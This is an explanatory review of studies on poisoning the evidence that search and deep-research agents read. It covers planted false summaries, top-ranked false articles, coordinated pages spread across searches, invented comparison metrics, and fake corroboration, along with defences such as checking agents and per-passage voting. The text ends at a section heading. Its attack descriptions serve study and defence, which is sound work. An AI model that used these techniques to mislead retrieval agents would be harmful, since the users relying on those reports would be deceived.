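The researchers studied one GPT-5.4 run in detail. With clean evidence, it solved 81 tasks. With the false summary, it gave 12 correct answers, 87 planted answers and one other wrong answer. It gave the planted answer on all 19 tasks it had failed with clean evidence. The effect remains when yes-or-no tasks are excluded, where any wrong answer is also the planted one. GPT-5.4 switched answers on at least 62 of the 71 remaining tasks it had solved.

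The failure also occurred with a different agent program and a different search method. In MiroFlow, another research agent, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70 to 22 percent. When the original program used keyword search, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks on clean evidence and switched to the planted answer on all 23.

### Where the search goes wrong

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one relevant true record in every run that included the false summary, but it stopped searching sooner. The average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete route fell from 45 to 16 percent. Of the 68 solved tasks that switched, GPT-5.4 had retrieved a complete route in only 10.

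The drop in searches suggests that the agent accepts a direct answer instead of assembling one, but stopping early can't be the whole explanation. With clean evidence, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks but completed a route on only 45, so it solved at least 36 without completing one, perhaps by combining parts of both routes. Of the 16 runs that completed a route despite the false summary, at least 10 still gave the planted answer.

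The researchers chose three search logs as examples, and these contain both kinds of failure. In one, the agent had to find a code name. It searched twice, got the same five documents both times, and stopped before finding a record that connected the experiment to a name. It then gave the name from the false summary.

In another log, the agent was looking for a supplier with a current certification and three on-time deliveries in April. By its seventh search, it had found records showing that Palisade Coatings qualified and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the record of the late delivery again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. With clean evidence, it had found Palisade in five searches. In the third log, the agent also chose a branch that a retrieved record had already ruled out.

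To separate searching from reasoning, the researchers put all the records for each task directly into the prompt. GPT-5.4 then solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it, giving the planted answer on 8. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks whose answers had switched during a search. GPT-5.4 can work out most of these answers, and reject the summary, when every record is in the prompt.

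But this test changed more than the stopping point. The full prompt puts the records together, while a searching agent gets them in pieces, mixed with unrelated documents. The false summary was also one of about 17 or 18 documents in the full prompt, a smaller share than it would have in a page of five search results.

Other work also suggests that agents judge badly when to stop. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing documentation, cites a finding that in 76.5 percent of runs, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence. It also cites evidence that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact.

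Agents can also stop too late. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small agents, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, stopped and answered on at most 3 percent of questions after rating five search results in a row as useless. A rule that forced them to stop improved their results. If larger agents behave the same way, agents may end a search when they find text that looks like an answer, whether or not the evidence is sufficient.

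*DeepRewind* (2026) adds a check before a research agent commits to a claim and lets it undo commitments that later evidence contradicts. With these changes, an agent using GPT-4o, an older model, avoided adopting planted claims without independent support 29.5 percentage points more often.

### Changing the evidence and the instructions

The researchers also varied the false document, the true evidence and the instructions to GPT-5.4, one at a time. The baseline for every row below is the same 81 tasks, which GPT-5.4 had solved on clean evidence.

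| Change | Accuracy with the false summary | Solved tasks that switched |
|---|---|---|
| None (false trade review) | 12% | 84.0% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35% | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12% | 82.7% |
| One route replaced by a true report that states the answer | 63% | 35.8% |
| Generic instruction to check the answer | 28% | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67% | 19.8% |
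| Instruction to cite two records before answering | 64% | 21.0% |

The forum post did less damage, but it was both anonymous and hedged, so its weaker wording may explain part of the difference. An audit report did no more damage than the trade review, so an attacker doesn't need an official-looking source.

Replacing one route with a direct true report raised accuracy from 12 to 63 percent. The false summary had been the only document that stated an answer outright, and the true report removed that advantage. GPT-5.4 still switched answers on 29 of the 81 tasks, so the true report gave only partial protection, as in Amirshahi and colleagues' paired test.

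The generic instruction was to have the agent make sure its documents supported the answer and keep searching instead of accepting the first plausible answer. This helped only a little, perhaps because the false summary supports the planted answer and so passes that check.

The last two instructions worked much better, but they are not fair defenses because they describe the attack. They warn that a summary stating an answer directly may be unreliable and tell the agent to follow the underlying records when the two conflict. That rule is always right in this benchmark because the only document that states an answer directly is false. On the open web, a direct statement is often correct, and the records behind it may be missing, out of date or wrong. The researchers therefore use these instructions to test whether GPT-5.4 can recover, and it usually can. A fair test of the instructions as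 defenses would include tasks in which the summary is right and the records mislead.

### Finding a refutation and using it

*DRNOISE* separates the two kinds of failure with a short formula. Take a search in which the agent has seen the false claim but nothing that disproves it. Let r be the probability that the agent retrieves a refutation before it stops, and d the probability that it gives the planted answer. Then

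d = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁,

where δ₀ is the probability of giving the planted answer without having found a refutation, and δ₁ is the probability of giving it despite having found one. The formula divides all searches into those that find a refutation and those that don't, then adds up the planted answers from each.

A longer or better-targeted search raises r, and better use of the evidence lowers δ₁. When the prompt included every record, r was 1, so the 8 percent adoption rate in that test estimates δ₁. During searches, δ₁ seems to have been much higher. If every complete route contains a refutation, GPT-5.4 ignored a refutation in at least 10 of 16 cases. This estimate is rough because the researchers recorded which documents the searches returned, not whether the excerpts showed the decisive facts.

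The formula also shows how stopping early can ruin an otherwise perfect agent. Suppose the agent always gives the planted answer if it stops without a refutation (δ₀ = 1) and never gives it after finding one (δ₁ = 0). The refutation takes m more steps, and before each step the agent stops with probability s. It reaches the end only if it continues every time, so r = (1 − s)^m and

d = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

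Even a modest tendency to stop early can make an agent fail almost every time when the truth takes many steps to establish. If the agent has a 0.2 chance of stopping at each step, it reaches a refutation that takes three steps with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so it fails 48.8 percent of the time. With ten steps, it fails 89.3 percent of the time.

In this construction, the agent stops early only after seeing a direct answer. Without the false summary, it always finishes searching and answers with 100 percent accuracy, so a developer who tested it only on clean evidence would miss this weakness. Allowing more searches wouldn't help, because the agent ends the search itself.

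Real searches also fail to turn up anything useful some of the time. If each search makes progress with probability p, then at every stage the agent may stop, advance, or stay where it is and try again. With no limit on searches, the probability that it advances before it stops is

(1 − s)p ÷ (s + (1 − s)p).

With s = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. The agent gets through three stages with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or 29.6 percent, and fails 70.4 percent of the time.

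The paper's theorem turns this calculation into an upper limit on planted answers. Let G be the probability of getting through all m stages within the allowed number of searches, and let ε be the largest value that δ₁ can take. Then

d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε) × G.

The limit holds only if the agent's chance of stopping is at most s and its chance of progress is at least p at every point before it finds a refutation, not just on average. The true records must also be accurate, and the search must be able to reach them. The theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that never thinks of the right query, because its p is 0.

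The paper does not estimate s or p for any model, so the formula shows how collapse can happen but doesn't predict how often it will. Many agents will do better than the limit, since one that stops early may still guess correctly. The limit may also be too loose to be useful for GPT-5.4. If ε is as high as 10 in 16, the theorem can't guarantee an adoption rate below 62.5 percent, however long the agent searches.

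### A false article at the top of the results

In DRNoise, the truth is always harder to read than the falsehood. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found a similar collapse in a test that, judging from their worked example, usually lacks this imbalance. They had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. In the corrupted condition, they placed one false article at the top of the search results and left every true article available.

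In the worked example, a research agent has to find the maximum penalty under a fictional law on AI agents. Four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an invented study, and attributes the lower figure to an abandoned draft. Like some of the planted texts in the last section, it presents the correct answer as out of date.

Each model answered every question ten times in each condition.

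| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models' accuracy barely fell because, like Qwen3-32B's, it was already close to zero. The others lost between 65 and 86 percent of their original accuracy. All of them had been told to be skeptical, to expect errors and fabrications, and to compare several sources, so this test also suggests that generic warnings offer little protection.

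GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, counting both searches and articles opened. It therefore hardly looked further, though a contradiction between sources is a reason to do so. GPT-5.4 cut its search short in DRNoise, but GPT-5 did not on average do so here, possibly because true articles stating the answer were easy to find in this test and left it less work to abandon.

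Individual runs failed whether the model searched very little or a great deal. In the penalty example, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles on the same question, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. On another question, it made 162 tool calls and put the events of a timeline in the wrong order. The models' stated confidence generally stayed high while their accuracy collapsed, so a user could not have spotted the wrong answers by looking at confidence.

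To check that the questions were answerable, Shah and Ozgur had people try 50 of them with the same search tool. They were right 98 percent of the time without the false article and 93 percent with it. The sample is small and comes from one world. Annotators also saw each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the clean version. But the gap between 93 percent and GPT-5's 18.2 percent is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

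The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from placing the false article first. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models put too much trust in the first result, but they didn't test the same article lower in the results. They also describe the top position as giving a lower bound on vulnerability, which seems backwards because a false article probably does the most harm there.

### True documents that answer a different question

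An agent can go wrong even when every document is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took benchmark questions and changed one detail in each so that the answer changed too. They then wrote pages that answered the altered question and added them to the search results for the original. For example, a page might correctly give the number of studio albums that the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2001 to 2009, when the user asked about 2000 to 2009. They call it lazy grounding when an agent copies the page's answer without noticing that the dates differ.

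They tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and made ten such pages available per question. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 model-benchmark pairs. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest loss, falling from 69.3 to 52.0 percent on the xbench benchmark. It gave the altered question's answer 27.0 percent of the time on that benchmark.

Ten pages therefore did far less damage than the single document in DRNoise, most likely because these pages don't contradict the truth. Each page is explicit about which question it answers, so an agent can reject it by reading carefully, and other search results still support the correct answer. Agents would probably have given some of the wrong answers anyway, because a near miss is a natural mistake on a hard question.

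The effect also depended on how the agent searched. The added pages appeared in the results for all 100 xbench questions with both Tongyi and Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one on 74 questions and Gemini on 2, and Gemini's accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, Gemini improved from 43.0 to 52.3 percent with the added pages. In one case, it used the altered question's answer as a clue to the right one. A filter that removed all such pages would also remove useful evidence.

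Instructing GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and state what each piece of evidence supports reduced how often it adopted the altered answer, from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 52.0 to 53.7 percent, so it mostly replaced the altered answer with other wrong answers.

Some of these pages may not be true. Annotators checked 40 of the altered questions and could confirm the new answer for only 34, so the pages added for the other six may have been ordinary misinformation. But none of the 40 answers was correct for the original question, so an agent that copied one was still wrong.

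### Newer models

The closest tests of more recent models use different tasks. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, complete tasks on websites that contained a chart. When the researchers replaced the chart with a misleading version, average success fell from 77.42 to 43.24 percent. Part of this drop may have occurred because the models no longer had the accurate chart.

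*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search agents would recommend invented brands. The researchers added 770 pages promoting these brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. The false claim appeared as a bare assertion, as a mention in a natural-looking guide or review, or on a page with fake ratings, certificates and reports. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent that had seen an invented brand recommended it, first with a standard prompt and then with one that urged caution.

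| Model | Bare assertion | Guide or review | Fake corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 → 17.2 | 38.6 → 19.6 | 51.6 → 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 → 33.3 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 24.2 | 35.9 → 18.8 |

These rates are well below those in DRNoise, but they don't show that newer models are more robust. A shopping question has many acceptable answers, so an agent can ignore an invented brand without disproving anything. The measure is strict, since even calling the brand "worth considering" counts as a recommendation.

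The caution prompt helped Claude and Kimi much more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all ten models tested, it raised the share of runs in which the agent sought and read independent evidence about the invented brand from about 2 to 17 percent. An agent visibly accepted the brand and then read independent evidence in only 23 of the cautioned runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those. This sample is small and leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, whose logs don't show its reasoning. Bi and colleagues conclude that such checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but these counts suggest that it usually does, and that the problem is how rarely agents check.

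## False documents in long research reports: number, timing and source

*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, published in July 2026, tests agents that write long reports on open questions, whereas the agents in DRNoise and the Synthetic Web had to find short answers. It varies how many false documents an agent can find, when they appear, who seems to have published them and how they are written. One false document again caused most of the damage, and adding more made little difference for most systems. Timing mattered more, as a false document that appeared just before the agent wrote its report caused about twice as much damage as one that appeared at the start.

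### How the test works

The study uses 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of research assignments. For each task, the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro generated a specific false conclusion and documents to support it. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when its orientation is uncertain. The false documents describe a nonexistent keyword, presented as new in a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian. According to these documents, the keyword solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3 percent and is already used by 92 percent of research groups in the field.

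Each document has one of three levels of authority and one of four styles, with five institutions at each level. That makes 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the quality checks. The researchers also checked all 100 false conclusions by hand against primary sources and official records.

The researchers tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The agents searched the real web, and the researchers inserted the false documents into the search results without publishing anything online. True pages stayed available, but they didn't always contradict the false conclusion. Some of the conclusions concern things that don't exist, such as an unknown keyword, and few web pages say that such a keyword doesn't exist. In DRNoise, by contrast, the collection always held records that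 disproved the false summary.

A report counts as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorses that conclusion as its own. Quoting the claim, attributing it to a source, calling it uncertain or rejecting it doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. The adoption rates understate how often false material reached the reader, because a report that spends a paragraph on the invented keyword and adds a note of caution still counts as a success for the agent.

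### One document or five

The table gives the mean adoption rate across the six combinations of program and model. The dose is the number of false documents available to the search.

| False documents available | Reports adopting the false conclusion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 54.7% | +54.7 |
| 2 | 59.5% | +4.8 |
| 3 | 61.0% | +1.5 |
| 4 | 60.3% | −0.7 |
| 5 | 58.3% | −2.0 |

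The curve falls slightly after three false documents, which can't happen if every task has a fixed threshold. None of the six combinations rose steadily either. Each had only 100 reports for each number of false documents, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the small changes after the first document. If every task did have a fixed threshold, one document would be enough for about 55 percent of tasks, another 6 percent would need two or three, and five would not be enough for the rest.

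The second and third documents may have made the agent more likely to find a false document without adding any persuasive force. With three available, at least one reached the agent in 91.5 percent of runs on average, and the agent adopted the false conclusion in about two thirds of those runs. If a single document reached the agent in 82 percent of runs and was just as persuasive, adoption would be 54.7 percent, which matches the rate observed with one document. This explanation is a guess, because the study reports how often false documents reached the agent only for the three-document case.

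In the fixed collections, damage often levelled off because no more planted texts could get into the retrieved results. Lack of space is a poor explanation for the levelling off here, since each search returned ten results and there were never more than five false documents.

Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial research agent, responded differently, adopting the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one false document and 54 percent with three. The rate stayed between 50 and 56 percent with four or five. The rise from 27 to 54 reports in 100 is too large to be chance. For about a quarter of the tasks, Gemini seems to have needed two or three documents that agreed before adopting the false conclusion.

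However, the researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the false documents through its interface for local sources and left its online search on. Gemini therefore didn't have to find the documents, and it could tell them apart from what it found online. With one file, it may have tended to attribute the claim to that file, which doesn't count as adoption. With three files from different institutions, it may have seen the claim as established. The open programs might have responded in the same way if they had received the documents as files, so the difference in how adoption changed with the number of documents may come from how they were supplied and not from Gemini itself.

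### Finding a document and believing it

For the test with three documents, the researchers separated retrieval from belief, the two hurdles that a planted text has to clear:

| Program and model | Runs that retrieved a false document | Of those, reports that adopted it | All reports that adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
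| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker had a much lower failure rate than DeerFlow (55 percent against 76), mostly because it retrieved false documents less often. Once it had retrieved one, it adopted the document's conclusion about as often as DeerFlow did. With Qwen3.5-397B, the two programs retrieved false documents equally often, but WebThinker adopted their conclusions less often. Only the gap with Intern-S1-Pro is statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest of the three models on a general index of ability, was not the most resistant in either program.

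Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, also measured how often a page was retrieved separately from how often its planted content appeared in the report, but they planted much less text. They added about 13 words to the search-result snippet of one page that searches on the topic often return, such as a page with user comments. In the report-writing system Co-STORM, the page appeared in 60.6 percent of runs, and whenever it appeared, its content entered the system's store of knowledge. The planted content appeared in 30.7 percent of reports, or about half of those where the page had been retrieved.

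OmniThink, another report-writing system, was more resistant, mentioning the planted content in 23.1 to 41.7 percent of the cases where it retrieved the page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov attribute this to a step that keeps only the three passages that best match the topic, which removes some of the planted text. Because this step selects for relevance, it would protect less against a whole document written to match the question.

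### When the document arrives

In a separate experiment, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* kept the limit at three false documents and varied when they appeared. In one condition, the researchers put them in the results of the agent's first search. In another, the documents could appear in later searches if they matched the query. In the last, the researchers added them to the end of the final search's results, and all earlier results were clean.

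| When the false documents appeared | All six combinations | DeerFlow | WebThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 40.5% | 53.3% | 27.7% |
| Later searches | 44.2% | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| End of the last search | 85.5% | 83.3% | 87.7% |

Dilution can't be the only reason that later research weakens an early falsehood, because the final share of false text doesn't depend on when the false documents appear. If an agent runs eight searches and reads ten results from each, three false documents make up less than 4 percent of everything it has read by the end, whether they came first or last.

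If an agent receives false documents after its first search, it still has seven chances to find something that contradicts the false claim or answers the question better. It also condenses its notes along the way and may drop a claim that nothing else supports. If the false documents arrive after the last search, the agent has only the report left to write, and those documents are its newest material.

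The two programs fit this account. DeerFlow keeps retrieved documents in its notes and passes them to the part that writes the report. WebThinker splits the task into finer questions, compresses what it reads and drafts the report section by section, so an early document goes through more steps where it could be lost. WebThinker's adoption rate was about half of DeerFlow's when the false documents came first, but no lower when they came last. Its resistance to early documents therefore seems to come from the extra steps rather than from a better ability to reject false documents during writing.

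Part of the difference between conditions could come from whether runs received the false documents at all. In the "later searches" condition, documents appeared only if they matched a query, so some runs may never have retrieved one. The first and last conditions both placed the documents directly in the results, so comparing their rates, 40.5 and 85.5 percent, is fairer. Guaranteed delivery alone can't explain the 85.5 percent, because in the main test only about two thirds of the runs that retrieved a false document adopted it.

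More searching doesn't always help, and whether it does may depend on whether there is evidence to find that disproves the false claim. Bi and colleagues found that agents that searched for themselves resisted invented brands better than models that received all the retrieved pages at once, although they were no better at recognizing bad evidence. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern in DRNoise, where it did far better with every record in its prompt, including the facts that disproved the false summary. No such record exists for an invented brand, so a full prompt gives a model little to refute it with.

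### Search rank, authority and style

The position of false documents in the search results hardly affected adoption. Mean adoption was 66.2 percent with the documents at the top, 64.5 percent at the bottom, and 65.5 percent at the ranks the search gave them. This weakens the suggestion from the Synthetic Web test that agents were misled because the false article came first. Order may have little effect on an agent that reads all ten results.

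The natural-rank condition appears to repeat the main test with three documents, which gave 61.0 percent, so the 4.5-point gap between the two also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. That gap is nearly as large as the gain from adding a second document.

Apparent authority and style had larger effects:

| False documents | Six open combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
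| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social post | 37.5% | 28% |

The comparison largely isolates the effect of a source's authority, because the researchers told the writing model to change only the apparent publisher and web address and to keep the quality of the writing the same. A claim that appeared to come from a leading institute misled the open programs more often than one from a hobbyist forum, but the forum version still misled them 46.2 percent of the time. Gemini was far more sensitive to the apparent source and almost ignored papers from obscure ones.

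The style comparison is harder to interpret because the styles also differ in length. The instructions asked for 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper, 700 to 1,100 for a blog, 450 to 800 for a news article and 120 to 300 for a post. Adoption follows the same order. A longer document has room for more invented methods, figures and detail, and it takes up more of what the agent reads. The researchers conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than the publisher's authority, but they would need papers and posts of equal length to separate the effect of format from the effect of detail.

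### Checks before and after the research

The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. Before the research, they told it to treat retrieved information as unverified, look for primary or independent sources, and qualify or leave out weakly supported claims. After the research, a second agent running on the same model searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

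| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Checking agent after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The instruction and the checking agent both helped, but how much depended heavily on the model. Combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 57 percent with the instruction alone, 58 percent with the checking agent alone and 62 percent with both. The combination brought no visible gain for that model, but it may not have made matters worse, because a difference of four or five reports in 100 could be chance.

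The checking agent can miss false claims because it searches the same mixture of true and false documents as the original agent. If the report recommends the invented Gaussian keyword, the checker searches for that keyword, and the pages most likely to mention it are the false ones. They agree with the report, so the checker can mark the claim as supported. This search may be even more likely to return false documents than the original research was, because the claim uses their exact vocabulary. If three of them name different institutions, they also look like independent confirmation.

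The models could apparently recognize the documents as false when asked directly. Five models with web search checked the 5,933 documents, and all five classed every document as misleading. Three of these models also ran the research agents. A model could therefore reject a document when its only task was to check it, but adopt that document's conclusion when writing a report.

The researchers kept only documents that all five verifiers had rejected and sent the others back for rewriting, so this perfect score isn't a measured detection rate. They also warned the verifiers about forged web addresses and told them to reject any claim they couldn't find support for. Many true but obscure claims would fail that test too. The study doesn't report how often the verifiers reject genuine documents, which one would need to know to judge whether an agent could use such a check on everything it reads.

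*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable estimate. GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, screened search results before an agent saw them. It caught 44.2 percent of the unreliable websites and roughly halved the rate at which agents were misled. A simple warning in the prompt had little effect. The paper, too, describes a gap between what a model can identify when asked and what it acts on as an agent.

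### One unreliable website among real results

SafeSearch tests how agents behave when a single bad website appears among real search results. It has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, biased content, advertising, harmful output and prompt injection. The bad website always comes last in the results and appears only in the agent's first search.

GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe response in 90.5 percent of runs when it received the results for the user's question. The rate fell to 77.8 percent when it could choose its own searches and to 57.4 percent in a deep-research program that breaks the question into parts. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misled in 4.6 percent of runs when it chose its own searches.

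Those averages overstate how well deep research protected against false claims. On misinformation alone, GPT-4.1-mini's rates in the three arrangements were 96.7, 90.6 and 77.2 percent. The overall rate fell by 20.4 points between the last two arrangements, but about 14 of those points came from prompt injection, where the rate dropped from 79.4 to 9.4 percent.

The rates also depend on how Dong and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, behaved safely without the bad website and was misled with it. This ensures that every case can mislead at least one model, but it favours cases that mislead weak models. The 90.5 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary bad website would mislead GPT-4.1-mini.

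Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 naturally occurring, highly ranked search results and found that 380, or 4.3 percent, came from content farms or similar sites. An agent that reads dozens of results for a report will often read at least one from such a site. In a separate sample of 1,000 health questions, turning on search changed a model's yes-or-no position on 46, often toward accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

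SafeSearch also shows that continuing to search helps. The table gives the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini was misled under different search limits, both when it chose how many searches to run and when the researchers made it run every search allowed.

| Arrangement | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own searches, free to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Own searches, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
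| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the search limit did not help the model that chose its own searches, because it usually stopped early. When it had to continue, each extra search returned only real results, and the model was misled half as often with nine searches as when it was free to stop. This agrees with the timing experiment, since the misleading website came first and later research could displace it.

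### Pages that turn up in every search

Extra searching protects an agent only if later searches return less false material than the first. Breadcrumbing, an attack published in 2026, exploits this condition. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, places it among attacks that insert entries directly into search results. A single false page loses influence as the agent keeps reading, but when coordinated pages are spread across the searches, the agent encounters them at each step. If this is right, the number of false entries per round of searching measures such an agent's exposure better than the total does.

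The timing experiment gives this idea some support. Adoption was 40.5 percent when false documents appeared in the first search, 44.2 percent when they could appear only in later searches, and 61.0 percent in the main test, where they could apparently appear in any search. All three conditions had a limit of three false documents. The number of searches that return false material may matter more than how many false documents exist, which would also explain why going from one document to five changed so little.

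Planted pages can also influence which searches the agent runs next. Luo and colleagues planted pages that introduced an invented measure for comparing products, on which the attacker's product could do well, without claiming that any product was better than its rivals. An agent that accepts such a measure can plan its later research around it. This method made the attacker's product the top choice in 16 to 28 percent of reports, while the same number of planted pages using ordinary promotion or embedded instructions had almost no effect. The experiment included 3,520 runs, some of which tested other attacks and defences.

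Luo and colleagues then labelled each piece of information with the number of sites it came from, so that the agent could see when a measure had only one source. The labels helped without lowering the quality of the research, but an attacker could get past them by adding a second site.

### When no other page mentions the subject

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. As with the invented quotation from Moldova, the only pages about the tracker were false.

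Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied false beliefs using 540 claims about invented things, such as a Xiaomi wristband called Rowan. In one test, they gave the small model Qwen3-8B ten search results about a claim and replaced background pages with fabricated articles one at a time. The model accepted 4.1 percent of the claims with no search results, 88.1 percent when one of the ten results was fabricated, and at least 98.0 percent when five or more were.

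In Yu and colleagues' test, the threshold for nearly nine in ten claims was a single result, or 10 percent of the evidence. GPT-4.1 lost no visible accuracy on health questions when two of ten segments were false. The two tests used different models, but the rest of the evidence also differed. The other eight health segments supported the right answer, while Yu and colleagues had checked that none of their nine background pages mentioned the invented thing, so those pages gave the model little reason to reject the claim.

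In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, acceptance of the false claim varied widely between models, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. The experiment put six agents in a network. One promoted the claim, and the other five searched, exchanged messages, kept notes and published an article whenever they accepted it. After ten rounds, the average acceptance rate was 35.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9 percent for Claude Opus 5, 50.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 85.0 percent for Qwen3-8B and 94.5 percent for the larger Qwen3-32B.

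In such a network, the number of false documents can grow without further effort from the attacker. In the first round of one trial, a GPT-5.5 agent found one article about the Rowan wristband and two pages about other Xiaomi products. It answered "uncertain" because no independent source supported the article. In the next round, all three of its search results described the Rowan. The original promoter had written one, and two agents that now accepted the claim had written the others. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

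The damage occurs even without this feedback, at least with Qwen3-8B. When Yu and colleagues stopped the other agents from publishing, the model's acceptance rate fell only from 84.4 to 83.1 percent. Removing the promoter after the fourth round hardly changed acceptance either, because its articles stayed online.

Evidence against the false claim reduced acceptance more than a general caution did. A reminder to think independently lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance of the claim from 84.4 to 79.7 percent, while adding one article that disputed the claim lowered it to 57.1 percent. A notice saying that the claim was false lowered acceptance to 27.8 percent. The notice went directly to every agent, whereas the article had to turn up in a search and compete with the false ones already there.

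## Methods with a proved limit on corrupted passages

The thresholds in the earlier experiments depend on which false documents the researchers used. TrustRAG, for example, stopped most of the answers planted by PoisonedRAG but far fewer of those planted by a stronger attack. A proof can instead cover every passage an attacker could write, as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a stated limit.

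### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of limit with the breakdown point, the share of bad data an estimate tolerates before those data can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose five thermometers in a room read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The mean and the median are both 20. If the last thermometer fails and reads 1,022, the mean jumps to 220 while the median stays at 20, and a larger error would move the mean further. With two faulty readings, the median stays between the lowest and highest of the three sound ones, but three faulty readings can put it anywhere. The median therefore tolerates any number of bad readings short of half, while the mean tolerates none.

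Plain RAG puts all the passages in one prompt, so nothing limits how far a single passage can change the answer. It therefore resembles the mean, while a method that gives each passage one vote resembles the median.

### One vote per passage

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced such a method, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It gives the model the question with one passage at a time, so a false passage can affect only the answer based on it. RobustRAG tells the model to reply "I don't know" if the passage has nothing relevant, then drops those replies and combines the rest.

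For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. Free-form answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as two different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a passage that repeats "Fuji" fifty times adds only one to the count for "Fuji". The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

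Another version combines the passages as the model writes. At each step, the model predicts the next word from each passage separately. The method adds up each word's probabilities across the passages and picks the word with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one false passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. In longer texts, when the totals are close, the method uses the word the model would have written without any passages.

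### What the certificate requires

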